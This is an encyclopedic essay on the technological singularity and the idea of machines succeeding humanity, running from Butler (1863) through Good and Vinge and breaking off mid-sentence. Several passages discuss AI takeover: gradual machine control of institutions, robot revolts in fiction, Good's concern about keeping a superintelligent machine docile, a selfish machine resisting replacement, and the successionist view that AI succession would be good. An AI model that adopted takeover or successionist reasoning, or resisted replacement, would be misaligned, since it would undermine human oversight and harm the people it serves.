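# The technological singularity and the idea that robots will inherit human history

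## What the singularity means and what robots could inherit

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and people as they now are can no longer predict or govern the future. The word comes from mathematics. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that a mathematical singularity is a point where a graph runs off towards infinity and its equation no longer gives meaningful values, and that physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole. Most people who speak of a technological singularity expect it to come with superintelligence, an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field.

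An older idea, discussed alongside the singularity, is that machines may inherit what people have held until now if they come to outdo people at thinking. Since 1863 writers have described such machines as successors, children, heirs or rulers, and sometimes as humanity itself in a new form. The two ideas are separable, since a machine could surpass people without inheriting anything from them. Each idea also combines several claims that need different evidence.

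### Three claims under one name

In 2007, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI whose work it supported. He divided people's ideas about the singularity into three schools of thought, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of accelerating change holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version, progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves that forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who expects the singularity around 2045, is its best-known advocate.

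Yudkowsky called another school the event horizon, after the boundary of the region around a black hole that light cannot escape. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and that the future will then differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can know what a smarter mind would do without being at least as smart. Yudkowsky attributed this view to the science fiction author Vernor Vinge and considered it the original meaning of "singularity."

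The remaining school is the intelligence explosion. I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind. People now call this process recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the systems that carry out the next round. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and AI reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop the process.

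Any of these can be true without the others. Computer chips, for example, have shown accelerating change without the other two. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1975, a trend that Walsh (2016) cites as reasonably accurate in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Human engineers achieved this doubling, and the trend made the future of computing easier to predict.

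If a laboratory built a superhuman machine after two centuries of steady effort, and that machine were no better than its builders at improving machines, progress would not accelerate before or after its arrival. People would still share the world with a mind whose plans they could not follow. Walsh similarly expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway growth improbable, because people might have to program much of that intelligence painfully themselves.

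An intelligence explosion could begin even after a century of stagnation if one machine crossed the threshold. It might not even make the future entirely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated the event horizon with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But a spectator who can't predict the next move can still make a sensible bet on who will win, so "absolutely unpredictable" looks too strong. If people knew a superior mind's goals, they could predict something about the outcome, though very little about how it would get there.

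The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky granted, but the strong claims contradict one another. A forecast for 2099 that extends today's chip trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI conflicts with the event horizon claim that the future beyond that point can't be predicted. It also assumes that progress will continue at its old pace after faster minds start driving it, which an intelligence explosion rules out.

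Some writers do not separate acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Amnon Eden of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, spent several years collecting arguments on both sides, and in *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century share all three. This may well describe what advocates tend to believe, but a person can accept some of the parts without the others, as Eden's own counterexample shows. The physicist Eric Chaisson traces the rate at which energy flows through a given mass, from galaxies through living things to aeroplanes. He accepts that complexity is accelerating and that something smarter than people may emerge, but he denies that there would be any break, because on a cosmic scale the step need not matter more than earlier ones did.

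### Growth that reaches infinity

Talk of the singularity also runs together two kinds of growth that differ, on paper, by a single exponent.

In exponential growth the rate of increase is proportional to the quantity itself:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x₀·e^(kt)

Here x₀ is the starting value and k is a constant. The doubling time is about 0.69/k, so if k is 0.1 a year, the quantity doubles every 6.9 years forever. It becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date, and no date on the curve is special.

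In hyperbolic growth the rate of increase is proportional to the square of the quantity:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t)

Dividing by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, and solving for x gives the formula. The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x₀), where x becomes infinite. If x starts at 1 and k is again 0.1, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 10. Growth proportional to any power of x above 1 also reaches infinity at a finite date.

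Walsh objected to the word "singularity" on two grounds. First, many advocates of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, but an exponential function such as 2^t has no mathematical singularity, unlike 1/(1 − t). Second, intelligence that grows exponentially on one scale grows in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and nobody has shown which scale is the natural one. Both objections weaken any claim that the mathematics breaks down at a particular date on an exponential curve, because that date only marks a threshold the forecaster chose. They weaken Good's argument less, since it requires machines to get far ahead of people but doesn't require infinite growth.

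There is one famous case in which researchers fitted a true hyperbola to human history and named the day. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, all at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, so that a population levels off, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that people differ because they communicate. They form coalitions, and in the end the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. More people then means a more effective coalition, and growth speeds up as numbers rise. The team fitted this assumption to 24 estimates of world population running from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

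N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. The typical deviation from the data was about 7 percent. Because the exponent is so close to 1, this is very nearly the simple hyperbola above, and the doubling time is always about half the time left: 34 years in 1960, under 14 in 2000.

The paper is playful in places. It calculates that, with the evidence of their times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. Running the formula backwards gives a lone "Adam" some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

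| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 1 July 2026 | more than 470 | 8.3 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The last actual figure is based on a United Nations projection, reproduced in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), of 8.30 billion people on 1 July and growth of 0.83 percent a year, which gives about 8.33 billion on the day itself. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 8.2 billion in July. Even if doomsday is moved to 2032, the late end of the forecast's margin of error, the formula's result for November 2026 is still far too high, at some 33 billion people.

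The formula did well for a long time. Two years after the paper, the demographer Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*). But Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the real population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom The Week also quotes, says the population fell behind from about 1993. A difference of a year is unsurprising because the two curves cross at a shallow angle.

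The fit failed because the growth rate stopped rising with the number of people. According to UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, Cohen dates the rate's peak to the early 1960s, so the central assumption was failing almost as the paper appeared. The optimistic half of the argument held up, and DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, credits von Foerster with seeing that ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. But better-fed and better-connected people had fewer children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and INED, the French institute for demographic studies, puts the world average at 2.23 children per woman in its table *All countries*.

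Near its end, the 1960 paper imagined a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half and the average family to just above two children. Both changes then happened without any single mechanism controlling them. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the proposal as proof that von Foerster expected a brake on growth and never believed in his doomsday. The 1960 paper's subtitle supports this reading, since it makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. The arithmetic was sound, but population did not keep growing that way.

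UA.News wrongly calls the model exponential. Exponential growth at the formula's 1960 rate, about 1.5 percent a year, would take the population from 3.0 billion to about 8.1 billion by November 2026, whereas the formula predicts an infinite population by then. The exponential forecast would look impressive today, though partly by luck, because real growth averaged nearly 1.8 percent a year until 2000 and then dropped well below 1.5 percent.

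A model that predicts infinity stops applying before it gets there. According to The Week, a retrospective in *Science* in October 2026 repeated an early objection from demographers that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. The formula predicts faster doubling than that from May 2025, so anyone could have known in 1960 that it would fail by then at the latest. It actually failed about 30 years earlier, for a reason unrelated to the length of pregnancy. The date when a model reaches infinity therefore limits how long the model can hold, but doesn't indicate what will make it fail or when. The population still more than doubled along the way. Curves of technological progress may likewise include a real period of steep growth, even though the infinity at the end is not real. Later researchers tried to measure the exponent for AI research itself because the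 important questions are what slows the growth and how far it has gone by then.

The Extropians, a group enthusiastic about enhancing human beings through technology, once defined the singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest, just before it begins to slow. The human population passed the equivalent point in the early 1960s, when its growth rate peaked. Yudkowsky objected that this definition identifies a moment without explaining why it matters.

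### What could pass to machines

An estate normally passes to someone else when its owner dies, under rules that a court will enforce. Writers who say that machines will inherit from humanity usually leave out these conditions. Machines could inherit at least five different things: humanity's leading place, its knowledge and culture, individual human minds, human values, and human property and institutions.

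Of the things robots could inherit, the leading place is the one people would most clearly lose by passing it on. A successor here means a being, or kind of being, that takes over that place, whether or not people survive. Walsh describes the singularity in roughly these terms, as the moment when a new and more intelligent "species" starts to inhabit the earth. People might live on under such a successor much as other apes do under people.

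Knowledge is different because copying it takes nothing from its original owners. A machine could absorb the contents of every library on earth while people kept the libraries and stayed in charge of the machine. Whether that counts as inheritance is debatable. A warehouse of hard drives can also hold a culture's knowledge, but few people would call it an heir. A machine seems to be an heir only if it does something with what it has received, such as continuing scientific research or composing new music.

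Individual minds could pass to machines through whole brain emulation, also called uploading, which means running a copy of a particular person's brain as software. The emulation would remember having been the person who died. It could be the same person, who has then survived rather than left an heir, or a new person who has inherited the dead person's memories, and better brain scanners would not settle which description is right.

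Values are the hardest item to verify, since a machine could recite them perfectly and act on none of them. They also affect what it would mean to inherit the other items on the list. A successor that took humanity's place and knew its books, but cared about nothing that people care about, would resemble a conqueror more than an heir.

Property and institutions, including firms, money, courts and states, depend on law, which does not currently treat machines as owners. However, machines can gain control without legal ownership. If a company's directors approve whatever its software recommends, people still own the shares, but the software in effect makes the decisions. Control could pass to machines gradually in this way, with no clear date for the change.

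Eden separates two scenarios that newspapers often confuse, and each has a different heir. In one, separate machine minds become superintelligent, which storytellers usually portray as a catastrophe. In the other, people raise their own intelligence by joining their biology to technology, and their descendants escape disease, ageing and hunger. This second scenario is the usual form of merger, the view that people will join with machines so that no separate successor replaces them. The adjective "posthuman" describes beings or an age in which intelligence has moved well beyond present human limits. It applies to both scenarios, which is partly why they are confused. Uploading is hard to place in either scenario, because an emulation is software that began as a person.

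Older authors mostly use "robots" to mean machines with bodies, while present authors often mean software, which may have no body and can run in many copies at once. Eden blames films such as *The Terminator*, with its army of malevolent metal soldiers, for keeping the older image alive, although most serious writers on the risk worry about software that is indifferent to people. The difference matters when reading older texts, because a claim about factory labour may depend on machines having bodies, whereas a claim about who does the thinking usually does not.

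Finally, predicting that machines will take over is different from judging that this would be good. Muehlhauser (2012) made three claims: there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100; vastly superhuman AI would probably follow through an intelligence explosion; and an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefit. The first two are forecasts, but the third also depends on what is worth having, so a reader can accept both forecasts and reject it. Supporters of AI succession do something similar. They hold that AI will take over from humanity and that this is acceptable or good, a view that opponents often call successionism. Someone could also find the prospect attractive but think it will never happen.

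The verb "inherit" makes it easy to confuse whether robots will take over from humans with whether they would have a right to, because an heir normally has a right to what he receives. "Seize" could describe the same events but would imply that the robots had no such right.

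## Machines as the next step in evolution, 1863 to 1951

The idea that machines will succeed people is about eighty years older than the electronic computer. It came from readers of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) who applied his account of living things to machinery. Machines that built other machines had already unsettled people. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) quotes an 1844 novel by Benjamin Disraeli, the future British prime minister, whose narrator describes industrial Manchester and calls the sight of machines making machines "the mystery of mysteries". Darwin then explained how small changes from one generation to the next could add up to a new kind of creature.

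In July 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray used boats to explain natural selection to readers of *The Atlantic*. An owner fits a new rudder to an old boat, the best designs spread, and the others go out of use. If boats could breed, Gray added, they would pass on these changes the way cattle do. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines, this may be the first published comparison between biological evolution and technology. Gray used the boats only as an illustration, but three years later Samuel Butler based a forecast on the same comparison.

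### Samuel Butler's three positions

Butler was an English clergyman's son who had emigrated to New Zealand to farm sheep, and he read Darwin there with enthusiasm. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines", which he signed "Cellarius". It is among the early pieces in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), and its argument runs as follows:

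1. Machines have a line of descent, which starts with the lever and leads up to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day.
2. People decide which machines to copy. Usefulness to people therefore does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants.
3. Human choice acts faster than nature, so machines improve faster than living things.
4. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and this power will be to machines what intellect has been to people.
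5. In the course of ages machines will become the superior race, and people will be to them what horses and dogs are to people.
6. The machines will treat people kindly, because they need people to feed, repair and breed them.
7. People should nevertheless destroy every machine at once. If they find that they can't, their slavery has already begun.

Butler supported the idea that machines descend from earlier machines with mock natural history. He compared the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe to an animal's rudimentary organ. The knob had once been broad and flat, so that a hot pipe could stand on a table without marking it, but it had since shrunk. Watches, he wrote, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks as extinct as the great prehistoric reptiles.

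Natural selection requires reproduction, and the steam engines of 1863 could not reproduce. Butler's answer was to treat people as the breeders. Manufacturers can improve a line of engines by choosing which ones to build again, much as a farmer improves a flock by choosing which sheep to breed. Machines could therefore improve, and perhaps even become dominant, without reproducing by themselves, which they would need to do only to outlast people.

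Butler's promise that machines will treat people kindly depends on machines being unable to reproduce. He compared machines without people to Britain with all its animals dead and no foreign trade. Many people would die in such a Britain, and the machines would do as badly or worse. But he also wrote that people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines", and that factories were already using machinery to make machinery. If people got their wish, the machines would lose their reason to be kind. Butler never resolved this. He wrote that people would always control the breeding of machines, and a few lines later that machines might develop reproductive organs after all.

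It is also unclear why selecting machines for usefulness would make them our masters, since farmers who breed cattle for milk do not end up ruled by their cattle. Butler's evidence was that more men every day spent their lives tending machines. This shows dependence, which he treated as defeat, but people also depend on wheat without being ruled by it. His better point is that machines would not have to want to rule. Each purchase of a better machine can be sensible on its own, and together the purchases can leave people unable to give machines up.

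Two years later Butler rejected this view in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts"), which *The Press* printed on 29 July 1865, after he had returned to England. He called it a mistake to treat machines as creatures and to predict their triumph, and he blamed the mistake on "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself. He now argued that machines are limbs that people make instead of growing. An ape that learned to carry a stick had added a limb to its body, and its descendants had gone on to add spades, ships and umbrellas. A pocket-book held part of its owner's memory, and a railway train was a foot that five hundred people could share. Bees had stayed much the same for centuries because they had only their slowly changing bodies, whereas man had become a "vertebrate machinate mammal".

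On this view people have no successor, because any power the machines gain belongs to their owners. Children inherit the tools and institutions that their ancestors added, but Butler saw that they would not all receive the same share. He argued that if money buys limbs, rich and poor differ in their physical organisation more than the human races that his contemporaries classified. He joked that the Rothschilds, the banking family, were the most astonishing organisms the world had seen. He admitted that these remarks were open to question, but they still point to a difficulty for anyone who hopes that people will merge with machines, since the machines would have owners and some people could own more than others.

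Butler's third position appeared in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country whose people have given up most machinery. Taylor and Dorin recount that he returned to the problem of reproduction in three chapters called "The Book of the Machines". He argued that a complicated machine is more like a city than a single animal, and that other machines have helped to produce nearly every machine. Many plants need bees to breed, and only some of the ants in a colony breed. If plants and ants still count as reproducing, he reasoned, so can machines, even though producing a new one takes a whole industry, including people.

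Butler also had a new explanation for how useful machines could end up in charge. They had "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". People pay for better machines because they profit from them, and the machines that spread are the ones that give people what they want, which may differ from what is good for them. Like parasites, machines could gain control this way without being cleverer than their hosts. Butler feared that machines would make the weak as capable as the strong, so that selection would no longer maintain the human body and it would waste away. E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, imagined a similar decline in "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live underground and a global Machine supplies everything they need.

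### How far Butler was joking

Reviewers took the machine chapters as an attack on Darwin, and Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 to deny it. He called his theory about machines "obviously absurd" and explained that he had first developed it "for mere fun". When he put it into *Erewhon*, he wanted to show how easily an ingenious writer can make an absurdity plausible. His concealed target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity by analogy with nature. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler again denied laughing at Darwin. He was surprised that no reviewer had spotted the book he was targeting with his "specious misuse of analogy", but he still declined to name it.

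Butler had a reason to play the theory down, since he admired Darwin and had just learned that people thought he was mocking him. He had also rewritten and enlarged the 1863 letter twice, which suggests that it was more than a joke. But he seems to have been more serious about machines as limbs. He recalled in 1901 that his second newspaper article had led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit*, which he still believed to be sound. Another letter, which his editor Henry Festing Jones printed just before *Darwin among the Machines*, seems to concern the 1865 essay, because it quotes a sentence very like one in the essay. In that letter, Butler claimed that he had written the piece "upon tea, not upon whiskey", and hardly a sentence of it without deliberation.

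Butler invented the successor theory but disowned it and kept the rival theory. Later writers took up the successor theory in earnest, among them the roboticist Hans Moravec, who revived the evolutionary argument in 1988. Whether Butler meant the theory seriously does not settle whether it is right. If the analogy between machines and animals is specious, it must fail at some step, and the weakest is the step from human dependence on machines to machine rule.

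### Evolution without a breeder, and minds without feeling

Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, then a young Cambridge fellow and later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a small discussion club. He wanted to know how far mechanism could explain the mind. He imagined a machine full of wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine would link them with a band and tighten it a little. After enough repetitions, turning one wheel would turn the other, much as the smell of baking can bring bread to mind. The machine would also learn from the good and bad results of its actions.

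Marshall then supposed that the machine "might make others like itself", with small accidental differences. Those best at supplying themselves with fuel would run the longest, so natural selection would fully apply to them. Unlike Butler's machines, which needed people to choose among them, Marshall's would improve without a breeder. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he thought that selection could also give such machines sympathy and moral character. But he was proposing a model of the mind, not forecasting a takeover. His paper remained unpublished until 1994, so it is unlikely to have influenced the fiction that followed.

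The novelist George Eliot reached a wider public with "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Its gloomy narrator, arguing with an optimistic friend called Trost, expects machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves to put unskilled workers out of a job first and the most gifted people last. In this forecast humanity, by then "pale, pulpy, and cretinous", dies out. Butler thought she had copied *Erewhon*, but she knew Darwin, had read the *Origin* within days of its publication, and could easily have arrived at the idea on her own.

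Eliot raised a problem that Butler had passed over. Butler had given his machines minds in "a state of perpetual calm", free from envy, greed and shame. Eliot's narrator imagines machines with no inner life at all, which carry on silent speeches and debates with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". If such machines are possible, a successor could continue everything people do without anyone benefiting from it. A person who expects machines to take over would still have to ask whether they feel anything before calling the result good.

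### Robots on the stage and in the magazines

The Czech writer Karel Čapek gave humanity's imagined successors their usual name, "robot", in his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which was published in 1920, opened in Prague in January 1921 and appeared in English in 1923. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* traces the word to *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. In the play, an island factory makes Robots from an artificial living substance, not metal, and sells them as workers, each of whom replaces two and a half people. Harry Domin, the general manager, promises that within ten years goods will cost practically nothing, poverty will end, and people will live only to perfect themselves. Alquist, the company's builder, objects that there was some virtue in toil.

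The Robots are strong and clever, but at first they want nothing and go to the stamping mill without complaint. Then governments train them as soldiers, and the physiologist Dr. Gall secretly makes a few hundred of them more irritable and more human because Helena, Domin's wife, hopes to improve their lives. These few are enough to lead a worldwide revolt. In their manifesto the Robots call man a parasite, reversing Butler's accusation against the machines, and give orders to kill everyone but spare the factories.

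The managers still believe they are safe, because the Robots cannot reproduce. The method for making them exists only in a manuscript by old Rossum, who discovered the living substance. Domin plans to sail away with it and wait until the Robots realise they can't make more of themselves, when he expects them to be "on their knees". He also wants to build factories in every country, so that Robots of different colours and languages will hate one another too much to unite. But Helena burned the manuscript that morning.

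Čapek tested Butler's reason for expecting machines to be kind. In 1863 Butler had argued that machines would look after people because they needed people to breed them. The Robots also need people for this, yet they kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. According to *RUR*, an online guide to the play, they then discover that their machines turn out only "bloody chunks of meat". Facing extinction, they beg Alquist to rediscover the secret of making Robots. Dependence protects people only if the machines that depend on them know it and act on it in time.

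Jordan points out that people in the play have already lost the ability to have children, so they would have needed a successor even without the revolt. At the end, two of the altered Robots, the ones who have become most like people, fall in love, and Alquist sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

Machines became more independent in stories published in American magazines. In "Automata", which the British writer S. Fowler Wright published in *Weird Tales* in 1929, machines no longer need people to service them, and they design their own offspring. According to Taylor and Dorin, the story presents the machines' takeover as the inevitable next stage of evolution. In an early form of the event horizon claim, Wright compared people of the early twentieth century to the first ape that pulled branches together for shelter, which could not have foreseen a cathedral.

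John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) portrays machines more sympathetically. People and intelligent machines live together in peace, with people supplying creativity and machines logic, until invaders from another solar system attack Earth. The machines design a superintelligent machine to resist the invaders, which leads to a series of ever more sophisticated machines. The last one drives the invaders off, but too late to save humanity. Before the end, the last two human survivors console themselves that "the children of men still live" in the machines, whose better flesh is free of sickness and decay.

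Campbell's machines did not cause the extinction, so the characters can call them children without having to forgive them first. The machines had also lived alongside people and tried to defend them. Robert Moore Williams removed most of that connection in "Robots Return" (1938). Three robots travel from a distant planet to Earth to find out where their kind came from many thousands of years earlier, and are surprised to learn that people made them. People had built the robots' ancestors to go with them when they fled a dying Earth, but only the robots survived the journey. They settled on another world, where they reproduced and evolved.

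Taylor and Dorin group Williams with Čapek and Campbell as writers who saw robots as a way to extend humanity's reach beyond its extinction. That description fits Williams less well. His robots descend from people but have kept no memory that people existed, so they do not inherit human history, at least until they go back to look for it.

### Mechanised people and Turing's expectation

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), a work of speculation rather than fiction, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal expected people to evolve by replacing more and more of their bodies with synthetic parts. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end", he wrote, and mechanical man, though apparently a break with evolution, continues it. Butler held a similar position in 1865, but his machines added limbs to the body, while Bernal's would gradually replace it. Bernal also expected people to create artificial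 life, but to keep it as a helper and not let it evolve freely outside experiments.

Bernal imagined that space habitats would evolve. They would be hollow globes about ten miles across, each home to twenty or thirty thousand people. The inhabitants of one globe would build others, and as the globes multiplied, they would grow different and compete for sunlight and raw material. Some would eventually set out for other stars. Evolution would then act on machines with people living inside them, which makes it hard to say whether the machines or the people would be advancing.

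Bernal thought the main obstacle was psychological, because many people already hated mechanisation. They might overcome that hatred, or they might turn to a simpler life closer to nature. He also considered a future he called the most unexpected, though "not necessarily the most improbable", in which humanity splits into two races, one that takes the technological path and one that stays as it is. The first race would have merged with machines and continued humanity in a new form, but for the second race it would be a successor.

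In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work helped to found computer science, gave a talk called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He thought that machines able to think would soon outstrip people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said that people should therefore expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way that Butler describes in *Erewhon*. Butler had told Darwin that the idea was absurd, but Turing, who had worked with real computers, presented it as the likely consequence of building thinking machines.

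By then writers had described machines as masters who keep people like horses, as extra limbs, as parasites, as rebellious slaves and as children, and Bernal had added the possibility of a divided species. None of them had explained why the change should be sudden. Butler expected it to happen over "the course of ages", although he thought that machines improved far faster than animals. The magazine writers came closer, because their machines design the next generation themselves, and Campbell's survivors speak of evolution that "overnight leaps ahead". In another of his stories, "The Machine" (1935), the people of a distant planet set a thinking machine the task of making better versions of itself. But a storyteller can simply decide that each new design will arrive quickly, while an argument for sudden change would have to explain why a machine that improves machines should find each improvement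 sooner than the last.

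## From the intelligence explosion to the singularity, 1958 to 1998

In May 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology was changing human life ever faster. This acceleration seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them.

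In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted this passage as a forerunner of his own idea, but he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, with people still doing the inventing. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would only get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The difference matters for the idea of inheritance, because in von Neumann's singularity human affairs change beyond recognition but no other kind of being takes them over.

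### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for runaway progress, which Ulam's recollection does not include. He had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. According to Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the two men had talked about intelligent machines between shifts of code-breaking and games of chess.

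Good reached his argument in stages. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report on an early kind of artificial neural network, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. It might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

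Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how people might build such a machine. He argued that the hardest part would be to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution had taken billions of years to produce a baby and only a million of those years had gone into the human form. A machine equal to a baby would cost many times more than one equal to the lizard, but a machine equal to the baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

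The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Much of that paper is a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings, since Good believed that designers would need to understand more about brains, or about thought, before they could succeed. The argument for an explosion takes up a single paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
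2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

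Step 3 is fairly safe. If the machine is the best that people could design, and it designs better than people do, then it should be able to design something better than itself. The argument depends mostly on step 4, where Good assumes that this improvement can be repeated many times. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence has a scale on which the first machine scores 100. If its successors gain 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, they will never get past 120. If each successor is 10 percent better than the last, the scores run 100, 110, 121 and keep rising without limit. Steps 1 to 3 are compatible with either series. Even the second series would be slow if each redesign took twenty years, so an explosion also needs the redesigns to be quick. Philosophers and economists later wrote more formal versions of the argument to make these assumptions explicit.

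In the 1962 essay, Good himself raised the argument's weak point, that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, the main hope for explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women. He suggested in a footnote that one possible cause was that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organise, as some businesses and countries are too large to run well. He thought a ceiling was unlikely. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, even if it could. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

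Another difficulty is that the definition in step 1 compares the machine with one clever person at a time, but no single person designs and builds a computer. Samuel Butler had already observed in *Erewhon* that a whole industry produces each complicated machine. A machine could therefore outthink any engineer alive and still work more slowly than ten thousand engineers with their factories and test benches. People could build many such machines, and in 1962 Good expected machines to communicate so closely that whether they counted as one or several would be a matter of definition. But then the explosion could not begin until people had built enough machines, or the machines could build their own.

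Barrat points out that people who quote the paragraph often leave out the proviso in step 5 and the paper's first sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thought such machines were both necessary and dangerous. Under his proviso, people would have to learn from the machine how to control it, but they could trust its instructions only if it were already docile. The proviso therefore leaves open how to make the first machine docile, the problem he had raised in 1959.

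He had been more optimistic about politics. He wanted the United Nations to control a single machine, to prevent conflict between rival machines. He wrote "Oracles of the world unite!" and supposed that if the first two machines were American and Russian, they would make contact by satellite and decide to join together.

In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which suggests that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but does not refute his argument about what it would do afterwards. He may have come to doubt that argument himself. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for thirty years, told Barrat after Good's death that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, though she wanted to look through his papers before saying more.

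### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In 2001 he told the magazine *Locus* that he had first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. It had occurred to him then that things would be very different soon after anyone built a mind equal to a human one. People would no longer be the source of new ideas, so what came next would be in some sense unknowable.

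Vinge put this into print in a short column for *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that the singularity already troubled science fiction writers, who could set a story more than a century ahead only if a nuclear war in between slowed progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

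The claim that the future is unknowable therefore began partly as a complaint about the difficulty of writing fiction. A novelist needs characters, conversations and motives, and plausibly nobody can supply these for minds far above the human level. But that difficulty is only weak evidence that people can know nothing at all about a world with such minds in it.

Vinge works around the difficulty in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). Its characters have skipped over the singularity inside fields in which time stands still. When they come out, the rest of humanity has vanished from Earth, and they can only argue about whether the others died or became something greater. The novel spread the idea well before Vinge wrote his best-known paper. The guest editor who commissioned the magazine version of that paper, *Technological Singularity*, wrote in his introduction that the idea had haunted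 him since he read about it in the novel.

Vinge presented the paper itself at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. Its abstract announces that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and continues: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He saw four ways in which this could happen:

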